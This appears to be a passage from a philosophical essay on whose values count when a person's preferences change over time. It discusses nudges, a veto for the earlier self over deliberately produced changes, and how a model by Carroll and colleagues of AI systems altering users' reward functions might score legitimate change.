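The cautious form of the no-privileged-start view requires unanimity, so Ana's objection at 45 would block the treatment. But if every self she could become must agree, a fanatic she would become only under hypnosis could block an ordinary improvement, even though nobody intends to hypnotize her.

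### A limit on permissible change

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed judging a nudge by whether the person judges herself better off afterwards. Pettigrew takes up a worry that Paul and Sunstein later raised, that this test seems to go wrong when the nudge changes her values, since she may approve only because of the change. His alternative, as Carroll and colleagues report it, is that she should approve both before and after the nudge. The judgments he means already give some weight to her values at other times, so a man who would rather stay childless could still approve of adopting. But if they also give weight to the values of a later self that the nudge created, some of the original problem comes back.

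A different restriction would let a later self count in favour of an option only if the person beforehand, with full information, would accept the way that option changes her. She wouldn't need to share the new values already. The student in Callard's music class could pass, because she wants to learn to love the music. The reluctant father could pass too, if he accepts that looking after a child may change what he cares about. Ana would refuse to let a clinic replace her interests with a fridge, so the treated Ana's 10 would not count. Ordinary Bob would refuse as well.

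Carroll and colleagues can't express this restriction directly in their model, because its reward functions score the AI's actions and not changes from one reward function to another. They suggest scoring those changes in future work, to capture whether a change is legitimate.

With the restriction added, the whole-life, competent-moment and preferred-self views would all give the earlier self a veto over some later selves. This borrows from the present-self view, though the veto covers only methods of change, not every value she dislikes. We would also have to decide when to ask her. If asked on the sofa, Diana would refuse a nudge, but she might have agreed to the trainer last Sunday after a good night's sleep.

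Small changes are harder to control. Ana might accept each of a hundred steps and become someone she would have refused to become at the start. Asking her about the whole series of changes would prevent that, but it would also let Ana at 25 reject the slow changes that made her want to stay near her family. We could apply the restriction only to changes that somebody produces on purpose, not to ageing or ordinary experience. That would stop the clinic, but it might not stop a recommender system that changes people as a side effect of keeping them clicking, so the restriction would have to cover foreseeable side effects too.

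None of this helps the woman who is considering marriage. Nobody is manufacturing either of her later selves, and neither is easily pleased. Even if she accepts that marriage would raise her standards and single life would lower them, both scores on the diagonal are still 4.
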